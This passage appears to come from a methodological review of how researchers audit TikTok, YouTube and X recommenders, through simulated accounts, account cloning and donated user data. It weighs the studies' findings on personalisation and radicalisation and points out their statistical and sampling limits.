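Averaged over all personas, these changes had little effect. Only 2 of 18 estimates were statistically significant, and neither remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 estimates were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and joint tests found some effect on all six outcomes. Most likely, X responds to these signals in different directions for different kinds of user, so the effects cancel out in the average.

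### Cloning a TikTok account

To test whether TikTok's "Not Interested" button works, an auditor could train two accounts to show an interest in cooking and press the button on only one. But the accounts will have seen different videos by then, which might explain any later difference between them. Kaplan and colleagues solved this problem by copying one account's history into several others.

One audit of TikTok used the mobile app because about two-thirds of the platform's traffic comes from mobile devices. The auditors ran the app on emulated Android phones, with software doing the swiping and tapping. The app normally blocks interception of its encrypted traffic, so they disabled that protection and sent all the traffic through a proxy that kept a copy.

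The traffic included reports the app sent to TikTok about what the account had watched. To make a clone, the researchers altered these reports to look as if they came from a new account and sent them to TikTok's servers. TikTok rejects requests without a valid signature, so the researchers used the app's code to sign the altered reports. The new account then had the old one's viewing history without having played any videos.

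To check that cloning worked, they trained an account on cooking videos, cloned it four times, and fetched the next 200 recommendations for the original, the clones and three blank accounts. Their requests did not report any viewing, so the check did not affect the feeds. The clones received far more cooking videos than the blank accounts and were statistically indistinguishable from the original. With 200 videos per account, the test could have missed a modest difference between the clones and the original. Cloning also cannot copy searches, so a clone lacks the 25 videos its original watched during seeding. This matters little here because the experiment compares clones with other clones, which share the same history.

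The experiment had three phases of 200 videos each. In the first, an account watched every video on its topic. The researchers then made four clones of it. In the second phase, two clones skipped every video, while the other two watched videos on the topic and marked each one "Not Interested". Kaplan and colleagues call skipping an implicit signal and the button an explicit one. In the last phase, one clone from each pair went back to watching videos on the topic, while the other continued as before. The researchers ran the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting, alongside baseline accounts that skipped everything.

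A smaller trial on cooking had shown that both signals work. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped, and 4.75% for those that pressed the button, which was not significantly different from an account with no history of watching cooking. The main results were:

| | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of feed on the topic, interested account | 44.5% | 38% | 44.5% |
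| Share of feed on the topic, baseline account | 8.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Runs in which "Not Interested" cut the topic more than skipping did | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Runs with a relapse after skipping | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Runs with a relapse after "Not Interested" | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The comparison probably understates the button's effect, because accounts that pressed it had first watched the video, which TikTok normally treats as a sign of interest. They still usually saw less of the topic than accounts that skipped the video. TikTok puts the button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press, where many users may never find it.

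A "relapse" here means that the account that resumed watching saw significantly more of the topic than its twin, even if its feed did not return to its old level. An account can only resume watching if TikTok still shows it videos on the topic, and after 200 videos of pressing the button, few may have been left. That could explain some of the difference between the last two rows, and perhaps why betting, the rarer topic, relapsed less often than cooking. Even so, topics often returned once the account started watching them again, despite 200 videos of steady disinterest.

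### Repeating an audit

In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a simulated TikTok account that lingered on sad videos. After 224 videos, 93% of the videos TikTok showed it were about depression. Aarne copied this viewing rule as closely as possible and found little or no personalisation. Aarne thinks TikTok had probably changed its recommender in response to the story. A difference in method could also explain the result, because the newspaper never published its exact methods and Aarne's accounts used the website for hours at a time.

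In early 2025, Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat two academic audits of TikTok, the older from more than three years before. This took about nine person-months. One team's published code lacked essential parts, and the other team's link was broken. In one of the original audits, the accounts had also watched videos "of interest" for less time than other videos, which would have signaled less interest in them rather than more. TikTok had also changed. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in twenty was a livestream. In Italy, TikTok banned accounts so quickly that the audit could not run.

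The earlier studies found that following a creator affected the feed most and that watching beyond 75% of a video added little. In 2025, however, watching had the strongest effect, and watching a video four times had much more effect than watching it once or twice.

Some of that may be due to how Mosnar and colleagues measured personalisation. A common method is to check whether a feed moves towards less popular videos. Average play counts fell by 2% in accounts that watched randomly chosen videos for longer and by 38% in the control accounts, so the control accounts look more personalised. But when personalisation was measured by hashtag similarity, watching appeared to be the strongest factor.

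The website is another possible cause. After the audit, Mosnar and colleagues used EU data protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts. The watch histories were almost complete, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. The same was true of ordinary accounts used only on the website, while likes and follows made in the app appeared as expected. If the recommender never received the likes and follows, this audit can't show that they have become less important to TikTok.

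The 2025 results could plausibly mean that TikTok's algorithm now gives more weight to watching than to following, but they don't establish it. Mosnar and colleagues want auditors to publish their code, their full settings and the videos their accounts were shown, because without the old videos nobody can tell whether the algorithm changed or only the content did. They also recommend repeating audits over time and checking the platform's records afterwards. They conclude that auditors need the mobile app to test likes and follows. Kaplan and colleagues show that auditing through the app is possible, though their method depends on undocumented parts of the app that TikTok could change at any time.

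### Settings that change the conclusion

Some audits of YouTube find that it steers people towards popular videos, while others find that it leads them to fringe ones. To find out why, Chandio and colleagues trained accounts on 32 videos, either fringe or mainstream, then played one "seed" video on an unrelated topic and followed the recommendations for ten steps.

The seed video affected the recommendations more than the 32 training videos before it. Switching from a fringe seed to a mainstream one raised the average view count of the recommended videos by 1.5 or 2.9 million, depending on the training videos. Switching the whole training set changed it by 0.8 or 1.8 million. YouTube seems to weight the latest video heavily, so a careless choice of seed can undo much of the work an auditor puts into building a history.

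Depth mattered even more. Videos recommended right after the seed averaged 13.7 million views, while those at the tenth step averaged 6 million and came from a narrower range of channels. Auditors studying the same accounts could therefore report that YouTube promotes the mainstream if they stopped after one video, or that it creates a rabbit hole if they continued for ten. Chandio and colleagues recommend that auditors publish these settings and limit their conclusions to the settings they tested.

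They also tested some ways to save money. Using a browser with YouTube's cookies instead of a logged-in account made no significant difference, nor did loading a link instead of clicking it, or watching only part of each training video. This evidence is limited because each comparison used only four sets of recommendations per setting. For watching 50% of a video versus 25%, the 95% confidence interval ran from −3.5 to +1.5 million views, which includes an effect as large as that of changing the seed. Watching only part of each video may also not work on TikTok, since watching time clearly mattered in Mosnar and colleagues' audit.

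### Unrealistic users

Simulated users behave differently from most real ones. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts had a single interest, never liked or shared anything, and rejected unwanted videos more consistently than most people could. Kaplan and colleagues do not claim that real users would see effects of the same size. Morosini and colleagues told their model to like, follow or take some other action at least once every five posts, so that X would have enough data to learn from. By comparison, *PersonaAct* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the viewing of two people on short-video apps, who liked 6.5% of videos and commented on or shared 0.3%.

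Morosini and colleagues argue that their comparison of ages and genders needs only a rule that stays the same across accounts and is realistic enough to trigger personalisation, because any constant bias in the model cancels out when they subtract one group from the other. This argument is sound for that comparison, but it does not extend to estimates of how much toxic content a typical user sees, since the model's odd choices shape the feed.

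Zhao and colleagues propose training the model on real behaviour. They recorded 1,719 video views by their two volunteers, interviewed them, and tested how well a model could predict how long each would watch a video. Their error measure runs from 0, for a perfect prediction, to 2. Training on the records cut an off-the-shelf model's error from 1.16 to 0.62 for one volunteer and from 1.36 to 0.86 for the other. Removing the written persona from the trained model raised the first volunteer's error only from 0.62 to 0.63, which casts some doubt on audits that rely on a persona prompt alone.

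The trained model still imitated the volunteers poorly. For the first volunteer, its average error was 5.1 seconds, against a median viewing time of 5 seconds. For the second, training did not reduce the average error in seconds. Real viewing records are probably the right starting point, but two people are far too few to show how well the approach works in general.

### Few accounts and wrong labels

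Audits tend to collect many videos from few accounts. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025), for example, reports on more than 7,000 videos from ten youth and ten adult accounts. Videos in the same feed are not independent, because one early recommendation can influence hundreds of later ones.

The statistical test in Kaplan and colleagues' cooking trial treated 400 videos from two accounts as independent observations. If videos within an account had a correlation of 0.05, those 400 would carry about as much information as 37 independent ones. The fall from 30.5% to 16% after skipping would then no longer be statistically significant, although the fall to 4.75% after pressing "Not Interested" would still be. The fifteen repeated runs are more reassuring, because the button did significantly better than skipping in ten of them and there was no significant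 difference in the other five.

To account for correlation between results from the same account, auditors can use more accounts and treat the account as the unit of analysis. Morosini and colleagues allowed for this correlation when they calculated their margins of error. They used 1,120 accounts but had only 20 for each combination of persona and profile, so they call their results for individual personas exploratory and suggest using hundreds of personas in future.

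In many audits the labels also determine what the account does, so labelling errors can change its behaviour as well as blur the results. The model in Kaplan and colleagues' study missed 21% of cooking videos. The account skipped those, which signalled to TikTok that it disliked some of the videos it was meant to like. Four of the researchers had labelled a sample to check the model, and they agreed closely with one another. But they worked from the same text as the model, such as descriptions and hashtags, so the check could not catch errors on videos whose text doesn't indicate their content.

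Harmful content is harder to label than cooking because people disagree about what counts as harmful. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) cites research by Fasching and Lelkes, who found that different language models give substantially different labels to the same items. The researchers therefore compared four model families before choosing a model that can process video, then checked its labels against native speakers' labels for 300 videos. Labelling the rest cost about $50. At that price, auditors could afford to label every video with several models and have people review the videos whose labels differ.

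## Studies of data donated by users

Donated records show what real people watched, liked and skipped, so they avoid the problem of unrealistic users. Researchers can also link the records to a survey of the same people. But the people who agree to donate may differ from those who refuse.

### Exports, extensions and screen capture

Most studies use data exports, which are copies of the personal data a platform holds about a user. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people request these copies, and platforms usually provide them as downloadable files. Users in many other countries can request them too. The platform usually recorded the data before the donors heard of the study, so the donors are unlikely to have changed their behaviour for the researchers.

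A browser extension can record pages as they load. Masood and colleagues used one in their ten-minute browsing sessions to log which TikTok videos people watched and for how long. TikTok's website loads 5 to 11 videos at a time, so an extension can also record videos that reached the browser but that the user never scrolled to. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used an extension called RegretsReporter to collect reports from YouTube users about videos they wished they had not watched. Such reports are good for finding bad recommendations but poor for estimating how common they are, because people who install a complaints tool probably have more complaints than most.

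Extensions can also alter a feed for an experiment, but they work only in browsers.

Screen capture works for phone apps. Software on the donor's phone takes screenshots or records video, and a program then identifies the posts that appeared. The images can show advertisements and posts the donor scrolled past, even if the platform's export omits them. They can also include private messages and other people's photographs, which makes screen capture the most intrusive of these methods.

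### One TikTok export, from request to analysis

For *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023), Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues built a donation website and recruited 347 TikTok users through Twitter and Facebook. Each donor requested an export of their data in the app's settings and waited a few days for the file. It included their viewing history, likes, searches, shares, comments, followed accounts, private messages and login records.

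The donor then opened the file on the donation website. Before anything left the donor's device, the software deleted private messages, profile details, IP addresses and purchases. Donors had to share their viewing history, for which they received $5, and could share most other fields for an extra $1 each. At least 95% of donations included each optional field. The team also caught 31 duplicate or near-duplicate donations from people trying to get paid twice.

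Other tools filter data in the same way. Port, an open-source program, runs on the donor's device and extracts only what the researcher has specified. Dona, which handles messaging apps, keeps the time and length of each message and discards the text. In *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*, Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026) point out that such strict filtering suits only some questions, since researchers can't tell a supportive message from a hostile one by its length and timing.

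TikTok's viewing history gives only a link to each video and the time the user started watching it. Zannettou and colleagues looked up each link to learn what the video was about, but roughly 17% of the videos were no longer available. This is a serious gap for studies of harmful content, because TikTok removes videos that break its rules.

They also had to infer watch time from the start times:

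$$\hat w_i = t_{i+1} - t_i$$

Here $t_i$ is when the donor started video $i$. If someone starts a 15-second video at 20:00:00 and the next one at 20:00:12, they watched for about 12 seconds, or 80% of the video. If the next one starts 40 minutes later, they probably put the phone down. Zannettou and colleagues used a statistical model to sort the gaps into viewing and breaks, with the boundary at 105 seconds. The last video of each session therefore has no watch time, and their totals are lower bounds.

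The viewing history also doesn't record whether a video came from the recommender, a search or a friend's link. It contains nothing about the videos that TikTok's system considered but did not show, or how it scored them. A donated history can show that someone saw 30 videos about dieting, but not whether the system considered and rejected 300 others.

### Engagement over time

The donated histories contained 9.2 million video views from July 2020 to February 2022. On the first day of their records, donors watched an average of 107 videos over 29 minutes. After 80 days they watched more than 200 videos a day, and after 120 days they spent more than 50 minutes a day on TikTok. The share of videos they liked rose from 6% to 12% for accounts they didn't follow, and from 12% to 18% for accounts they did. But the share they watched to the end stayed at around 45%.

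Only 26% of the donors had 120 active days. The results were similar when Zannettou and colleagues analysed just this group, so the rise in use does not come from a changing mix of donors. However, they accepted only people with at least three months of activity, which excludes anyone who quit TikTok soon after joining, so the rise applies only to people who stayed. The first day of a record may also not be the donor's first day on TikTok, because exports cover a limited period.

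The figures on followed accounts show the recommender's influence more clearly. Over 120 days, the average number of accounts a donor followed grew from 40 to 350, yet videos from those accounts stayed at about 10% of views. Zannettou and colleagues think TikTok limits how often it shows these videos. This is plausible, since following nearly nine times as many accounts would otherwise probably raise the share.

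### How much of the feed follows a user's interests

Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, reused these donations to estimate how many recommendations follow interests the user has already shown. They took the first 1,000 videos from each of the 220 donors who had that many. They classed a video as personalised ("exploit") if it met any of seven conditions, such as sharing a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the user had liked, and as "explore" otherwise.

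Some videos share hashtags by chance, so Vombatkere and colleagues needed a baseline. They shuffled videos between donors, which should remove any personalisation, and about 20% of the videos still met a condition. The figure was 31% for five simulated accounts that acted at random and a little over 50% for the real users. The researchers concluded that TikTok follows users' interests in 30% to 50% of recommendations, where the lower figure comes from subtracting the 20% baseline from the real users' result.

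A simple model gives a figure inside that range. Suppose TikTok personalises a share $e$ of the feed, all of those videos meet a condition, and 20% of the rest do so by chance. If half the videos meet a condition, then

$$e + 0.2\,(1 - e) = 0.5$$

and $e$ is 37.5%. The true share could be higher, because TikTok might choose a video that similar users enjoyed even if it has no hashtag or creator in common with the user's earlier videos.

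Vombatkere and colleagues also conclude that liking and following affect personalisation most. The quarter of users with the most personalised feeds liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% for the least personalised quarter. This evidence is weaker, because several of the seven conditions can be met only if the user has liked or followed something. The feed of someone who likes many videos will score as more personalised even if TikTok ignores likes.

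In 2025, Mosnar and colleagues compared this estimate with results from their own simulated accounts. Their range was similar but extended lower, and accounts that followed creators received far fewer personalised videos. The researchers suggest that TikTok may now explore more with new users. But the follows missing from TikTok's records of that audit could also explain the result.

Masood and colleagues used an AI model that processes the videos themselves instead of relying on hashtags. They sorted the videos from their 100 donors into 100 groups by content, such as cooking or pets. To check the groups, they showed 22 people two pairs of videos, with only one pair drawn from a single group, and people identified that pair 85% of the time.

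On a typical day, TikTok showed a donor videos from about 52 groups, but the donor spent half their watch time on five of them. About four of those five were different the next day. Over six months, a donor's top five groups made up about a fifth of their watch time. Masood and colleagues describe this as narrow "micro-bubbles" within a session and variety over the long term.

Part of this pattern may be due to chance. Even someone whose interests never changed would have a different top five on different days, and choosing the top five after the fact makes each day look more concentrated than it was. Comparing the records with shuffled histories, as Vombatkere and colleagues did, would show how much of the turnover is not due to chance.

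### Who donates

Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, show how many participants a donation study can lose. They surveyed 1,590 TikTok users on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Six questions adapted from a Facebook addiction scale covered topics such as withdrawal and relapse. They classed people as "highly likely addicted" if they scored at least 3 out of 5 on four or more questions, or if they agreed that they were addicted to TikTok. This group was 27% of respondents.

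Yang and colleagues then invited all 1,590 people surveyed to donate their viewing history, and 430 signed up. Of those, 187 came back, 203 did not, and the remaining 40 are unaccounted for. Among the 187, 48 had fewer than 90 days of viewing history and 32 had files in the wrong format. That left 107 donors, or 6.7% of those invited.

Donors who were highly likely to be addicted watched TikTok for an average of 87 minutes a day, compared with 62 minutes for the moderately likely group and 50 for the less likely group. Their sessions were not longer, but they returned every four to five hours, while the less likely group returned every nine. Usage data alone did not identify addiction well. A model trained on four measures, including viewing time and the gaps between sessions, identified only 46% of the highly likely group when separating them from all other donors.

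The 27% figure comes from the survey, so the loss of donors does not affect it, although Prolific users may not resemble TikTok users in general. Averages from the donated data are much more exposed. If a share $r$ of the people surveyed donate, the error in an average is

$$\bar y_{\text{donors}} - \bar y_{\text{all}} = (1 - r)\,(\bar y_{\text{donors}} - \bar y_{\text{non-donors}})$$

With only 6.7% of people donating ($r$), the error in the study's average is almost as large as the difference between donors and non-donors. If donors watch 10 minutes a day more than non-donors, the study overstates average viewing by 9.3 minutes a day. If half the people had donated, the error would be 5 minutes.

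The survey covers the people who dropped out, so it can be used to partly correct for their absence. About 9% of the group classed as highly likely to be addicted ended up in the donated data, compared with 6% of everyone else. The 107 donors watched for about 67 minutes a day on average, but weighting the three groups by their share of the survey lowers this to about 64.

Weighting can't correct for differences within a group. If the heaviest users were too embarrassed to share their records, the 87-minute average is too low and the gap between the groups is too small. The 90-day rule may also have made the gap look smaller by removing light users, who probably belonged mostly to the less likely group. The comparison is sound only if donors resemble the non-donors in their own group, which is hard to check without the non-donors' records.

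A skewed sample is less likely to distort findings about how TikTok responds to a given person. If the system limits videos from followed accounts for everyone, a skewed sample can still show this. The skew matters more when the system treats different kinds of user differently and one kind rarely donates data.

Losses like these are common. *Do you have two minutes to talk about your data* (Keusch et al., 2024) studied more than 900 German Facebook users. About 80% said they were willing to donate, but only about a third of those did. People who trusted researchers more were more likely to be willing to donate and to succeed in doing so. Payment can also skew a sample. Zannettou and colleagues aimed their advertisements at people in the United States, yet 52% of their donors were in Africa. The researchers suspect the money was more attractive there.

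### Larger panels

More recent projects recruit from standing survey panels, so researchers already know something about the people they invite. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* (2026) followed 2,318 people in Germany who used at least one of TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. In 2024, 297 of them (12.8%) donated data from at least one platform. Only 5.8% of the TikTok users donated their TikTok data. About six months later, the researchers asked again, and 202 of the 297 did not donate, either because they declined or had left the panel.

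Donors could delete individual entries before uploading. Mostly first-time donors did so, and their deletions left significant gaps in the data. During the second round, Facebook changed the structure of its export, which broke the researchers' software, and they lost an unknown number of donations as a result.

NORC, a US research organisation, asks members of AmeriSpeak, a panel it recruits by random sampling from US households, to donate their data. Its analysis of TikTok, Facebook and Instagram data found that exposure to gambling content on TikTok was more than double that on Instagram. It also found that 10% of users saw about half of all gambling content, and a simulated account could not have shown how unevenly this content reaches the public.

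NORC says its findings can be generalised to the US population. Random sampling reduces bias in who is invited, but not in who accepts. NORC's description of the method does not give the number of donors or the donation rate, so it is hard to judge how far the claim holds.

### What the platforms leave out of exports

Even a representative group of donors would be of little use if their files were incomplete. In *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2026) tested exports from Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. They ran a simulated account on each platform for about thirty sessions in late 2024, logged everything the account did, and compared the log with the export. They also collected exports from real users in eight countries.

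| | TikTok | Instagram | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period the watch history covers | About 6 months, or 15 for some users | 2 weeks at most | The account's lifetime |
| Link to each watched video | Yes | No | Yes |
| Likes | Yes | Yes | Only in the separate Google export |
| Advertisements marked | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test account's viewing found in the export | 100% | All of the home feed, none of Reels | 99.5% |

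Instagram's data export is nearly useless for studying what the recommender behind Reels, its short-video feed, shows users. The file did include likes on Reels, which suggests that the company had recorded at least some of the activity. Yet when Karnam and colleagues surveyed 400 people in Germany, France, Italy and Spain, respondents found Instagram's export the easiest to understand.

Exports also vary between requests and between users. In one comparison, 12% of the entries in an earlier YouTube export were missing from a later one. Most were advertisements, and the rest were videos no longer on YouTube. TikTok gave some users 180 days of history and others about 455, even within Germany and within France.

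The GDPR also requires companies to tell people why they process the data, who receives it and how long they keep it. None of the three exports included this information. Karnam and colleagues acknowledge that some of it may be in the platforms' policy pages, but argue that it should accompany the data.

TikTok's exports were the most complete, but that result comes from one account over about two months. Zannettou and colleagues found a two-month gap in every donor's likes. Likes were also missing in Mosnar and colleagues' audit, which used the TikTok website. Karnam and colleagues' account had also used a desktop browser, but none of its likes were missing. The difference may come from the accounts or from a change at TikTok. Researchers who rely on exports should therefore run their own test account during the study.

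### Users' choices and the recommender's

Even a complete export from a representative group would leave a problem specific to donated data. What someone watches depends on both the recommender and the person:

$$P(\text{watch}) = P(\text{shown}) \times P(\text{watch} \mid \text{shown})$$

Suppose a YouTube user watches a political video on 12 of 100 visits. YouTube may have offered one on 60 visits and the user watched it 20% of the time, or offered one on 20 visits and the user watched it 60% of the time. The exported data is the same in both cases, although the recommender offered political videos three times as often in the first. An extension that records which videos are offered can distinguish the two cases.

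TikTok's history is more informative because it includes videos that people swiped away almost immediately. But this does not solve the problem, because people's reactions to earlier videos helped determine what TikTok showed them next, and the earlier videos may have influenced those reactions.

Masood and colleagues found, for example, that the videos just before a like resembled the liked video more than the videos just after it did. A run of similar videos may make people more likely to like one, or TikTok may respond to a like by showing something different. Among Zannettou and colleagues' donors, the share of videos watched to the end stayed flat, perhaps because TikTok can't predict attention any better, because it deliberately mixes in videos people will skip, or because users become pickier as their feeds improve. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change what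 the recommender shows some randomly chosen users and compare their behaviour with that of the rest.

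## Findings on drift in what users are shown

The best-known claim about feed drift is that YouTube leads its viewers to increasingly extreme videos. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Outsiders can test part of this claim by recording whether the recommendations get more extreme, but the effects on viewers' beliefs are much harder to record.

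### Links between channels

Early audits of YouTube traced where its recommendation links led. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) sorted 349 channels into mainstream media and three political groups: the Intellectual Dark Web, the Alt-lite and, at the far-right end, the Alt-right. They collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019. Alt-lite videos were easy to reach from Intellectual Dark Web channels, but Alt-right videos were reachable only through recommended channels, not recommended videos.

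In *Algorithmic Extremism*, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) sorted nearly 800 political channels into groups and estimated how much traffic recommendations would send between them. They concluded that the algorithm discourages users from watching extreme content.

The datasets of Ribeiro and colleagues and of Ledwich and Zaitsev differ less than their conclusions. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022), by Muhammad Haroon and colleagues, puts the share of paths that led from moderate to extreme channels at about 5% for Ribeiro and colleagues and 16% for Ledwich and Zaitsev, whose study cleared YouTube. Paths to the left, for which Ribeiro and colleagues had no category, account for 11 of those 16 points. For paths to the right, both studies found about 5%.

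Neither study used recommendations from accounts with a viewing history. McCann, in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, pointed out that Ledwich and Zaitsev's result therefore applies only to people new to YouTube. The link paths in the other study have the same limitation.

### What real viewers followed

A link from a moderate channel to an extreme one matters little if nobody clicks it. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, had 1,181 Americans install a browser extension that recorded the videos they watched and the ones YouTube recommended alongside them. It ran from July to December 2020. The researchers used existing lists to label 322 channels "alternative", including Joe Rogan's, and 290 "extremist", including David Duke's. They counted a "rabbit hole" only if an event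 met four conditions:

| Condition, added to those above it | Participants with at least one such event |
|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 7.3% |
| The video's channel was of a more extreme type than the last one | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 4.7% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 3.0% |

Events that met all four conditions made up 0.01% of video visits. A few committed people did most of the extreme viewing, and 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels. About half of the views of alternative and extremist videos came from links outside YouTube.

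The conditions about subscriptions are debatable, since someone who subscribed in 2018 because of a recommendation would count as a willing viewer. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. YouTube also recommended more alternative videos to committed viewers. When someone was watching an alternative video, 48% of the recommendations beside it led to another.

### Accounts with a political history

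Browsing records mix YouTube's choices with the viewer's. To isolate YouTube's, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 simulated accounts. Each watched 100 videos from one of five political categories, for 30 seconds each. The researchers scored a video's slant by looking at who shared it on Twitter. If those people followed $L$ well-known left-wing accounts and $R$ right-wing ones in total, then

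$$\text{slant} = \frac{R - L}{R + L}$$

which runs from −1 to +1. Videos above +0.6 counted as "very right" and those below −0.6 as "very left".

The homepage recommendations closely matched the training. The first recommendation was a very-right video for 65.5% of very-right accounts, and a very-left one for 58% of very-left accounts. Each account then started from a random training video and followed the "up next" suggestion 20 times. The average slant of the very-right videos shown to very-right accounts rose from 0.77 to 0.79, and that of the very-left videos shown to very-left accounts went from −0.75 to −0.79.

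Haroon and colleagues reasonably call these increases small, but the averages cover only videos already in the very-right or very-left category, so they could not have moved far. A shift from moderate to very-right videos would instead raise the share of very-right videos. For very-right accounts, that share was 70% higher than at the start after one step and 37% higher at the end of the trail. This looks more like personalisation taking over from a randomly chosen first video than a gradual drift.

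The accounts also encountered more videos from a list of 4,150 "problematic" channels, which included conspiracy theorists and white nationalists but also socialists and religious conservatives. These channels' share of recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36% of accounts encountered at least one of their videos. A share this small can still reach that many accounts. If each of 20 videos had an independent 2% chance of coming from the list, 33% of accounts would see at least one.

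### Counterfactual bots

These accounts always took YouTube's suggestion, so the audit can't show what a similar person would have watched without it. That person might have chosen something more partisan. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, built a comparison for this purpose:

1. They took real viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the company Nielsen records, and cut them into sequences of 120 videos.
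2. Four simulated accounts watched the first 60 videos of one person's sequence at the same time, which gave YouTube the same evidence about each account.
3. One account went on to watch the person's other 60 videos.
4. The other three stopped copying the person. One always played the "up next" video, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.
5. The researchers scored each video by its channel's politics, with zero as the centre and positive numbers to the right, and compared the last 60 videos.

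The gap between the copying account and a recommendation-following account estimates the user's own contribution:

$$\hat y^{\,\text{preference}} = y^{\,\text{user}} - y^{\,\text{recommender}}$$

If the videos the person chose average 0.15 and the "up next" videos average 0.05, the gap is 0.10, which means the person chose videos further to the right than those YouTube would have played. A negative gap would mean that YouTube's suggestions were further to the right than the person's choices.

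The experiment covered 125 people, of whom 93 were far-right viewers. Such viewers are rare, so the researchers deliberately over-sampled them, and they classified people by the first 60 videos only, to avoid selecting on the outcome. The gap was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right content in a person's history. For the "up next" account, their fitted model is roughly

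$$\hat y^{\,\text{preference}} \approx 0.029 - 0.001\,n_{\text{centre}} + 0.003\,n_{\text{far right}}$$

where each $n$ counts videos among the first 60. For someone with 30 centrist and 30 far-right videos, the gap is about 0.09, slightly more than one standard deviation of the scores. For someone with 60 centrist videos it is about −0.03. The published coefficients are too heavily rounded to put much weight on that last figure, but it suggests that the moderating effect belongs to far-right viewers and not to everyone.

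A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube stops recommending videos that match an old interest. Accounts watched 30 or 120 far-right videos, then watched videos from a centrist person's history. Far-right videos had nearly disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, regardless of how many far-right videos the account had watched. The homepage changed more slowly, and a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90 centrist videos.

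This experiment is the best evidence about YouTube because it compares a real person's choices with random picks from the recommendations, starting from the same viewing history. It still overstates the person's role, because earlier recommendations helped shape that history. Viewers also don't choose from the sidebar at random. If 3 of 20 suggestions are far-right, a far-right viewer may click all three, while a random pick will usually land on something milder. The experiment shows that YouTube's suggestions alone would not have kept these people watching such partisan videos, but not that they would have found the same videos without YouTube's help.

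### How fast TikTok follows an interest

YouTube viewers choose from a list, whereas TikTok plays the next video. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly TikTok's video stream adapts. The audit appeared in *EPJ Data Science* in February 2026.

From June to August 2024, researchers ran 42 simulated accounts, each assigned an interest in gaming, food or both. The language model GPT-3.5 Turbo classified each video as matching the account's interests or not, based on its description and hashtags. The accounts liked and rewatched matching videos and followed their creators. They skipped the rest after watching 5 to 10% of each video. Most accounts watched about 3,000 videos over a week.

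| Interest | Videos before the feed shifted (average) | Share of all videos that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 66 | 67.4% |
| Food | 140 | 52.3% |
| Both | 93 | 67.2% |

The researchers located the shift with a statistical test that detects when the share of matching videos changes. Around that point, the gaming share rose by about 0.9 percentage points with every video. In most accounts, the shift came within the first 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of use.

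The size of the amplification is harder to measure because TikTok removed the accounts meant to have no interests. Baumann and colleagues instead had to compare each interest's share of the feed with its share in accounts set up for a different interest. Food averaged 2.7% of the feed in five of the gaming accounts, so the food accounts were shown about 19 times as much. But gaming videos had displaced most other content in those five feeds. Food made up about 6.7% of the non-gaming videos, and compared with that share, the amplification is closer to 8 times.

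After the initial jump, the share of matching videos mostly levelled off. In the food accounts, the next video was about food 56% of the time after a food video and 50% of the time after an unrelated one, so one food video made another only slightly more likely. Even in the gaming accounts, about a third of the feed remained unrelated to gaming.

Baumann and colleagues also found that accounts shown more matching videos saw fewer distinct hashtags relative to the total, with a correlation of −0.92 for gaming. Some of this is nearly automatic, since gaming videos tend to share hashtags. It means the feed contained more gaming, and isn't separate evidence that TikTok narrowed the range of views within it.

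### Contested topics on TikTok

Pecher and colleagues asked whether TikTok treats contested topics the same way as gaming and food, which are harmless and plentiful. They used 68 accounts and five topics: flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change, US politics and, for comparison, cooking. Accounts on the four contested topics also had a stance, such as supporting or opposing vaccination. In US politics, "support" meant favouring Donald Trump and the right.

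The accounts used TikTok's website for up to about an hour a day. GPT-4.1 classified each video as fitting the account or not, based on the video's description, on-screen text and audio transcript. The account watched fitting videos to the end, liked and bookmarked them, and skipped the others after a second or two.

The model's accuracy in classifying stance ranged from 90% for vaccines to 100% for flat earth on the researchers' hand-labelled test set, but each topic had only 50 test videos. The researchers found these videos by searching for obvious phrases, so the model may be less accurate on an ordinary feed.

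The first 32 accounts, run in September 2025, each began by watching 25 cooking videos and 25 on its contested topic. Videos that matched either interest soon filled about 70% of the feed, but nearly all of them were about cooking. After three days the researchers gave each account another 25 videos on the contested topic, but this changed almost nothing.

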